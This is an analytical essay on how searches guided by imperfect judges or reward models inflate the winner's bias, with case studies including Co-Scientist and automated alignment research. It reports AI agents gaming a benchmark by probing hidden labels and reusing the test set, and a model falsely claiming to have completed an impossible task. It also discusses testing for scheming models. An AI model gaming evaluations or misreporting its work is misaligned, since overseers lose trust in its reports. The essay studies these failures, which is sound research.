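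One solution is to have a teaching assistant grade some of the essays and reward students for matching that grade. For the other essays, students could either earn peer-prediction rewards or receive a fixed payment. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer-prediction rewards requires more spot checks than the fixed payment does, for all the applicable peer-prediction methods they knew of.

Suppose students mark essays as good or bad. Reading an essay carefully takes effort worth 1 point, and matching the assistant's mark on a checked essay earns 10. Careful students match it 80% of the time and careless ones 50%, so careful students earn an average of 3 more points per checked essay. If students get a fixed number of points for each unchecked essay, careful marking is worthwhile when the assistant checks more than a third of the essays, whatever the other students do.

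Suppose students also earn 10 points for matching each other on the unchecked essays. If they all mark by length, they always match. If they all read carefully and make independent mistakes, they match only 68% of the time. Careful marking earns everyone more points only if the assistant checks more than about 68% of the essays, because the reward from spot checks has to outweigh the reward for agreeing on length.

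*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to language models. It rewards answers that help predict other models' answers, and it doesn't use correct labels. Models could perhaps also coordinate on an easily produced signal such as length. Spot checks would discourage this only if the checkers don't reward length themselves. Gao and colleagues assume that the teaching assistants are noisy but unbiased. If the assistants favour long essays, students who want to match their grades will learn to do the same.

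## What happens when a search keeps whatever the evaluator scores highest?

Even an evaluator that is right on average tends to overrate the candidate it scores highest, because selecting the highest score rewards both quality and errors in the candidate's favour.

### How a top score divides into quality and bias

Suppose quality and bias vary independently across candidates, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for bias, and there is no noise. Scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation σ is about 1.118. Quality contributes 80% of that variance and, because the distributions are normal, on average 80% of any score is quality and 20% is bias.

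The top score depends on the number of candidates, N. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, estimate the average highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 as

(0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This is about 2.50 for 100 draws and 3.86 for 10,000, and multiplying it by 1.118 gives the average top score. The table also shows the results when we swap the two standard deviations, so that bias varies twice as much as quality.

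| Candidates | Spread of quality and bias | Top score | Winner's quality | Winner's bias | Best quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1 and 0.5 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 | 3.86 |
| 100 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.31 | 0.86 | 3.45 | 1.93 |

The average bias across each pool is zero, but the winner's bias is positive and grows as the search widens. In the first pair of rows, searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's quality by 1.21, so the wider search is still worthwhile. In the second pair, it raises the winner's quality by only 0.30. The top score rises by 1.51 in both cases, and the distribution of scores is the same, so nobody can tell from the scores which case they are in.

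Searching more candidates also brings diminishing returns. A proof in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the highest of N draws is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million.

The thousand proposals fit the same pattern. If their scores average 62 with a standard deviation of 9, a top score of about 91 is typical. In the first case, the winner's 29-point lead over the average consists of about 23 points of quality and 6 of bias. In the second, the amounts are the reverse. Subtracting the 9 points from the earlier expert spot check would not reduce the winner's extra bias.

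Comparing the experts' scores with the judge's scores for each proposal would be more informative. For each extra point the judge gives, the experts' scores would rise by 0.8 points on average in the first case and by 0.2 in the second. This works only if the experts' biases are unrelated to the judge's biases and to the proposals' quality.

A limit on the bias doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose the judge overrates half of the candidates by 0.5 and underrates the other half by 0.5, while quality again has a standard deviation of 1. The winner comes from the overrated half about 94% of the time with 100 candidates and about 98% with 10,000. So in a wide search, the winner's bias will often be close to the maximum.

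### More candidates, more possible winners

If no bias exceeds B, any candidate within 2B of the top score could be the best. The number of such candidates depends on how crowded the scores are near the top. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) uses the phrase "lonely at the top" for a maximum with few scores near it.

In a large pool with normally distributed scores, the gap between first and second place averages about σ/√(2 ln N). The gap between second and third averages half of that, the next gap a third, and so on. Because the gaps shrink in this way, the average number of candidates within 2B of the top, including the winner, is approximately

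exp(2B√(2 ln N)/σ)

If 2B is half the scores' standard deviation, the formula gives about 5 possible winners among 100 candidates and about 9 among 10,000. The formula is accurate only for very large pools, and an exact calculation based on *Density of near-extreme events* gives about 3 and 6. Either way, the number roughly doubles, so a wider search finds higher-scoring candidates but leaves more doubt about which is best.

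How quickly the number of possible winners grows with N depends on the shape of the score distribution. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out faster than an exponential, so the top scores get closer together as N grows and more candidates could be the winner. *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that with an exponential tail, the spacing at the top does not depend on N. The number of possible winners then stays about the same. On a scale with a ceiling, such as 0 to 100, many candidates may crowd just below the limit. With real scores, anyone who has chosen B can count the candidates within 2B of the top score.

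### What fresh scores remove

Noise causes a separate problem called the *winner's curse*. When each candidate is scored only a few times, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, so its score overstates what it would get on average.

We can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first case. If a judge scores 100 candidates once each, the top score averages 3.07, made up of 2.05 quality, 0.51 bias and 0.51 noise. If the judge then scores the winner again, the new score averages 2.56, because rescoring removes the noise that helped the winner get selected but leaves the bias. Someone who saw the score fall by 0.51 might think they had fully corrected for selection, though half of the error would remain.

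Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by simulating people trying out different prompts for a language model. Every prompt had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and was tested on the same 500 questions. Reporting the best result overstated accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with three prompts and by 4.0 points with 50. A team that tried 50 prompts would appear to beat an equally good team that tried three in 94% of comparisons.

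Their remedy is to choose between prompts using some of the questions and measure performance on the rest, then repeat this with different splits and average the results. In the simulation, the remaining error was at most 0.3 points. But the questions had right answers, so removing the noise was enough to measure the true accuracy. With an LLM judge in place of an answer key, the same method would estimate only the judge's average score.

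Shah and Li (2026) studied this situation in *Holdout Best-of-N*. When a judge has scored every candidate three times, their method picks a winner using the first two scores and records the winner's third score. It then repeats this with each of the other two scores held out, and averages the three recorded scores. Shah and Li prove that this estimate is right on average for a search that chooses by two scores. No method can guarantee the same for a search that chooses by all three, unless the judge scores the winner once more.

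The guarantee applies to the judge's expected score, q + b, which Shah and Li point out can differ from quality as people judge it. The guarantee also requires independent scores. In one of their tests, part of each candidate's error was the same in all of its scores, as a bias would be. True values lay between 0 and 1, and the error's standard deviation was 0.4. The held-out scores overstated the winners' true values by an average of 0.18 when the shared part made up 40% of the error variance, and by 0.31 when it made up 80%.

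### When more search makes the result worse

In the normal example, a wider search always improves the winner on average, if only a little. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this isn't true in general. They studied *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chosen answer falls short of a good alternative by at most about

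C/N + √(N·ε²)

leaving out constants and a logarithm. Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the answers the language model typically writes, and C is larger when the language model rarely writes answers like the good alternative.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a good one. The second term grows, because a reward model can be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on rare ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly, below 1. Its average squared error is only 0.0001, but the search picks a worthless answer whenever its set includes one. That happens 0.1% of the time with ten answers, about 10% of the time with 1,000, and 63% of the time with 10,000.

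The formula is an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't show that every wide search does harm. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

The best N depends on C and ε, and measuring ε requires the true quality of some answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible in practice to know where harm begins, especially for a single prompt. They propose a method that favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the top scorer, and limits how strongly it can favour rare answers. Past a certain point, searching more widely can't reduce its performance below a guaranteed level. But the guarantee is weaker when the reward model is less accurate, and the method's best setting also depends on C and ε.

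Sriraman and Block (2026) later defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by *win rate*, how often the chosen answer is better than a typical one. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, though too large an N can still do harm. They prefer win rates partly because people usually compare answers in pairs, and it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists behind those comparisons. Using win rates avoids defining a numerical q, but somebody's comparisons still have to count as correct, and choosing N well depends on how often the reward model disagrees with them.

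Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple model of how a search can turn from helpful to harmful. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but the scores of incorrect ones are more spread out, σ_w > σ_c. In a small sample, the difference in means matters most, so the top scorer is usually more likely to be correct than a random answer. In a very large sample, the spread matters most, and the top scorer is almost certainly incorrect. The best incorrect answer typically catches up with the best correct one at about

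n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Research proposals could behave like this if the scores of unsound ones vary more because some hide their flaws better than others. Suppose the scores of sound proposals have a standard deviation of 1 and those of unsound ones 1.5. Then n* is about 7 if sound proposals score 1 point higher on average, about 90 if they score 1.5 points higher, and about 3,000 if they score 2 points higher. A modest mistake about the two groups could therefore lead someone to search far too widely.

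Yano and colleagues suggest estimating n* without correct answers by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers. This may work when the reward model mainly responds to correctness. If a judge mainly responds to style, the two curves may represent polished and plain proposals, in which case the estimate will not indicate when unsound proposals start to win.

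### Evolution steered by a judge

An evolutionary search selects repeatedly, so bias can build up over the rounds. When only the better-scoring half of the candidates survive a round, their scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If new candidates inherit their parents' quality and bias, and random changes restore the original spread, the average score in the normal example rises by 0.89 per round. After ten rounds it has risen by 8.9, far more than a single search could achieve. About 7.1 of that is quality and 1.8 is bias. If we swap the standard deviations of quality and bias, about 1.8 is quality and 7.1 is bias.

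Bias may also account for a larger share of the gains in score as the search continues. A good research idea presumably gets harder to improve, while an author can always polish the presentation a little more, and once quality stops rising, any further gain in score comes from bias.

Zhao and colleagues built a small search, with four candidates and three rounds. On a test of charts, replacing the judge's comments with bare scores lowered the final result from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100. So the comments helped, at least by the judge's own scoring, but they also show the program which features the judge rates highly. If the judge overrates a feature, its comments may lead the program to add more of it, and new candidates will then vary in the direction of the bias.

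The reported gains are hard to interpret for the same reason. On BigGen, a test of reasoning, planning and similar abilities, the average rating rose from 4.28 out of 5 for single answers to 4.90 for evolved ones, but an LLM judge gave those ratings too. On a set of software tasks, evolution raised the share of requirements met from 48% to 62%, while the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. Those percentages match two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall may be chance. Still, the measure that improved was the kind the search used to choose candidates.

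Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's stability to show that it was reliable. In the first test, they had it rate the same charts repeatedly with extra randomness in its output. In the second, they had it rate charts to which they had added visual noise or whose size they had changed. They report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between charts rather than between ratings of the same chart. It was 0.895 in the first test and 0.933 in the second, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

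In terms of the score equation, this measure is

Var(q + b)/(Var(q + b) + Var(e))

The intraclass correlation counts bias as consistency because its numerator includes the variance of bias as well as that of quality. Swapping the standard deviations of quality and bias leaves the correlation unchanged, although it cuts the winner's quality by three-quarters. More bias can raise the correlation. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and noise one of 0.4, the correlation is 0.86 without bias, 0.89 if bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.97 if it has one of 2. A judge that rated charts only by the number of colours would have a correlation close to 1.

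The distorted images test for one bias, sensitivity to image noise and size. They can't reveal a preference for certain colours or layouts, because the distorted chart keeps the same colours and layout. Zhao and colleagues also found that ratings varied less for charts with higher average scores. They suggest that people and models agree more easily about good work, but the scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern.

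Stability is still useful in a search because few candidates will survive by luck, and the search will move consistently towards whatever the judge scores highest. If the judge gives high scores to the wrong things, the search will reach them more efficiently with a stable judge than with an erratic one.

### Winners that someone can test

The problem is easier to see in a search whose results people can measure. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had language models repeatedly rewrite programs to make them faster. The search measured each program's speed and correctness on some cases and kept the best version. Gallego held back other cases until the search had finished. Of the 53 winners that were clearly faster on the original cases, 16 (30%) showed no similar gain on the held-back cases. Two of those fell short only because the held-back cases left no room for improvement.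 Most of the others depended on particular features of the original cases, although nobody had asked the models to exploit the test.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar experiences from months of automatically improving prompts for contract review and other work. The searches repeatedly found changes that raised the score by exploiting mistakes in the evaluation. In one case, the search removed correct rules from a prompt to match a wrong reference label.

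Gallego could count the failures because a computer can measure a program's speed on a new case. For the thousand proposals, the nearest substitute is a second judge that plays no part in the search. If its biases are unrelated to the first judge's, its score for the winner among 100 candidates will on average match the winner's true quality, which averages 2.24 in the first normal example and 0.56 in the second. But if the two judges' biases have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6, the second judge's scores will average 2.58 and 1.90. In the second example, that is about two-thirds of the winner's original score of 2.80, even though its true quality is only 0.56.

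## What can honestly be claimed about the winner?

A high score, even one that a second judge confirms, supports some claims about the winner but not others. Suppose a judge scores each of the thousand proposals once and then rescores the leading ones. The table orders six claims about the top proposal from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It scored highest | The scores, the number of candidates, and the exact judge and instructions | "Of 1,000 proposals, this one got the highest score from judge J, 91 out of 100." |
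| It does so again | Fresh scores that played no part in choosing it | "In 20 new runs it averaged 88, and the next best averaged 85." |
| Its lead survives named changes | Scores for versions that differ only in those features | "It stayed first when we reversed the order and shortened the leading proposals without changing their science." |
| Named experts agree | Expert scores for a stated sample, given without seeing the judge's | "Three soil chemists rated the top ten, and two of them put this one first." |
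| It is better unless the bias exceeds a stated value | A precise gap in scores | "It is better than the runner-up unless the judge favours it by 3 points or more." |
| It is better | The same gap, plus a limit on the bias | "It is better than the runner-up if, as we assume but cannot check, the judge favours it by less than 3 points." |

The first four claims are about what judges and experts did, so other people can check them by repeating the work. They aren't strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. Experts may prefer another proposal even if the winner still wins after every rewriting, and their agreement with the judge adds little if they like the same polished style. The fifth claim needs only the 3-point gap in scores, which gives a breakdown value of 1.5 if the bias on each proposal can go in either direction.

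The last claim always needs an assumption that does not come from the data. Suppose the runner-up is really 5 points better, but the judge favours the winner by 8 points because it uses a fashionable method. The winner would still have the same 3-point lead. It would also stay first after being shortened or moved down the list, since neither change removes the fashionable method. If the experts like the method too, their scores would also fit this explanation. We can reject it only by assuming that the judge's bias is not that large. Even a good record on older proposals supports that assumption only if the record applies to this one.

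*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies a similar principle to AI benchmarks: the further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can check whether it also solves textbook algebra problems by giving it some. A claim that it reasons as well as a human expert is much harder to support, because "reasoning" is a *construct*, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. Nobody can directly measure the quality of an untried research proposal either.

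### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's Co-Scientist system proposes research hypotheses for a goal that a scientist gives it. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports three kinds of evidence about the system, and each supports a different claim.

The system scores its own hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by wins and losses. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains points. Other parts of the system look for patterns in these results and use them to write new hypotheses. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computing time. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses.

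This rise in ratings shows only that the system's judge preferred the later hypotheses. Ratings would also rise if the hypotheses were becoming better suited to the judge without improving in quality. Gottweis and colleagues describe the rise as an improvement in quality, though they note that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth".

The ratings passed a test with known answers on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence about exam questions, but the judge may make different errors on new hypotheses. In another test, the part of the system that reviews hypotheses scored the novelty of ideas that scientists had already published. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. The novelty scores therefore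 depend on what the system can find, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that it may miss papers behind paywalls.

For 11 of the goals, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). But random rankings would average 2.5, give or take about 0.34 with only 11 goals, so chance could easily explain the lead. Co-Scientist also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions. Four language models also preferred Co-Scientist's outputs, but two of them were versions of Gemini 2.0, the model on which Co-Scientist ran.

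The laboratory tests are the strongest evidence, because their results did not depend on any evaluator's opinion. Oncologists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Three further drugs had no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In a separate project on liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of the three suggested targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

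Even these results show only that KIRA6 selectively inhibits KG-1a leukaemia cells in a dish, not leukaemia cells in general. KIRA6 halved the growth of KG-1a cells at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-leukaemia control cells. Two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive than the control cells.

The drug tests also don't show that the ranking works. Experts chose which highly ranked drugs to test, and the paper's main text reports no tests of low-ranked ones. If five drugs from the bottom of the list had done equally well, the ranking would have added nothing. In another test, researchers asked how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery they had made but not yet published. That is impressive, but a single success can't show how often the top-ranked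 hypothesis is right. Google DeepMind (2026) nevertheless calls Co-Scientist "one of the first examples of a reliable multi-agent system" for scientific thinking.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an alignment problem with a measurable result. A weak model labels some examples, a strong model learns from those imperfect labels, and the aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The measure of success is

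performance gap recovered = (P − W)/(C − W)

where P is the strong model's accuracy, W is the weak model's accuracy and C is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined agent-hours and about $18,000. Because the test examples had labels, we can say, without assuming anything about a judge's bias, that the agents' method did better on that test.

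Selection could still have inflated the 0.97. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which people use to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the cheating attempts it detected.

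On new datasets, which provided a fairer test, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, although the researchers allowed its settings to be retuned. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, trained with Anthropic's production system, a method from the agents improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done.

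Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are "fuzzier". It hopes that better ways to learn from weak supervision could eventually train AI researchers to evaluate those problems too. But calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, both to measure the strong model's accuracy and to determine what it could have achieved. On a problem without correct labels, nobody could use this score to check that the method still worked.

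*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the work to ten problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods using several public benchmarks but never saw one hidden benchmark. For every problem, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also improved larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. These results are much stronger evidence that the methods work beyond the tests used to find them.

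Several of the other results need narrower claims:

- The agents' methods outscored ideas from 28 human researchers, but the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upwards.
- Anthropic's short account reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception and humans closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Compared with the best human proposal, the agents' best method was only 20% better.
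- Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

The follow-up also included an experiment on a model much closer to production, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised this model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Petri served as a fresh test in the ten separate experiments because the agents did not optimise their methods for it, but in this experiment they did. The 65% is therefore a winning score from the evaluator that guided the search, and any bias in Petri could have contributed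 to it.

### Overall safety assessments

The hardest case is a claim that a new AI model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research behind such claims. That research would produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers cannot safely test for scheming by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals.

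Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after review will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 69%. Training agents to win reviewers' approval would have a similar effect because it discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and selection concentrates bias in the winner of a search in the same way.

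In this example, review still reduces the total number of errors from 100 to 26. But reviewers may find few errors in the finished work and wrongly conclude that few remain. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They also argue that an assessment could be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. For example, ten papers might each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first. If the theory is right, each paper is certain to give a reassuring result for a safe model and has a 50% chance of giving one for a scheming model. Ten reassuring results then reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

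Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would give reassuring results whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Someone who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90.

No experiment has tested the main steps of this argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models mislead people, such as a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible coding task in 29% of cases. But people caught those lies, so they don't show that undetected errors are common. It is also unknown how much the uncertainties in different AI-written studies would overlap.

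The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separates research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from conceptual research, which they mostly have to evaluate by thinking through the arguments. He thinks much alignment research is of the first kind, and points out that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Automated researchers could then do a lot of checkable work, including finding better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

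The ten benchmarked problems fit Carlsmith's hope well. The two views differ mainly over how much of a safety assessment will depend on judgements that experiments can't settle. An experiment can show that a training method reduces lying on a hidden benchmark, but someone must still judge whether the benchmark predicts how a more capable model will behave when it could gain from lying. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, while Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments involve many such judgements, for instance about which behaviours to look for.

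### What a report should state

Several proposed reporting practices would make the gap between evidence and claim easier to see. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends that papers on AI-generated findings state who or what evaluated the output, what evidence they obtained, how strong a claim that evidence supports, and why it doesn't yet support a stronger one. For the top proposal, the last of these statements might read: "No laboratory has tried it, and we know of no test of this judge on similar proposals."

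Salaudeen and colleagues offer a more detailed checklist, based on the kinds of *validity* that psychologists use to assess tests. One kind is criterion validity, or agreement with an established standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses this framework but leaves out criterion validity because no established standard exists for what it studies. A checklist can help readers notice such an omission, but they still have no standard to compare the results with.

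A report can also cite convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same quality agree. Two judges with the same bias would also agree, so the report should explain why its judges' errors might be independent.

When raters disagree, the report should state what the disagreement implies. Suppose one judge puts the winner 3 points ahead of the runner-up and another puts it 5 points behind. If both are measuring the same quality, at least one of them favours one of the two proposals by 4 points or more. Readers need this information to weigh the claim that the winner is better "unless the judge favours it by 3 points or more". On a moral question, the disagreement may reflect different values rather than errors. In that case, "60 of 100 parents found this acceptable" is more informative than an average score.

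### Acting without knowing which is best

Scores can still be useful for making decisions, even if "it is better" always depends on an untested assumption. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measurement can support valid claims if they are narrower. These narrower claims are often enough to act on.

Suppose a funder thinks that any proposal with a quality above 60 is worth its cost. The winner averaged 88 on fresh scoring, so funding it is justified unless the judge overrates it by 28 points or more. To call it better than the runner-up, the funder would have to assume that the judge favours it over the runner-up by less than 3 points. If the bias on any proposal is at most 10 points, the winner's quality is at least 78 and it is worth funding, even though the runner-up could be up to 17 points better. A bias shared by all the proposals would cancel out in a comparison between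 them, but it would still affect the decision to fund.

The same reasoning applies to Co-Scientist's drug suggestions. Four of the eight single drugs tested against leukaemia worked, which gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 84% for the success rate of drugs chosen the same way. If cell tests are cheap enough to be worthwhile at a 10% success rate, a laboratory can justify testing more drugs chosen this way without knowing whether the system's ranking or the oncologists' choices account for the successes.

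Sometimes the bounds justify waiting. Suppose a company will release a model only if the probability of scheming is below 1%. If there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten papers is wrong, the probability of scheming is about 9%, and the model fails. For the model to pass, the company would need to reduce the chance that the theory is wrong to below about 1%, or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.
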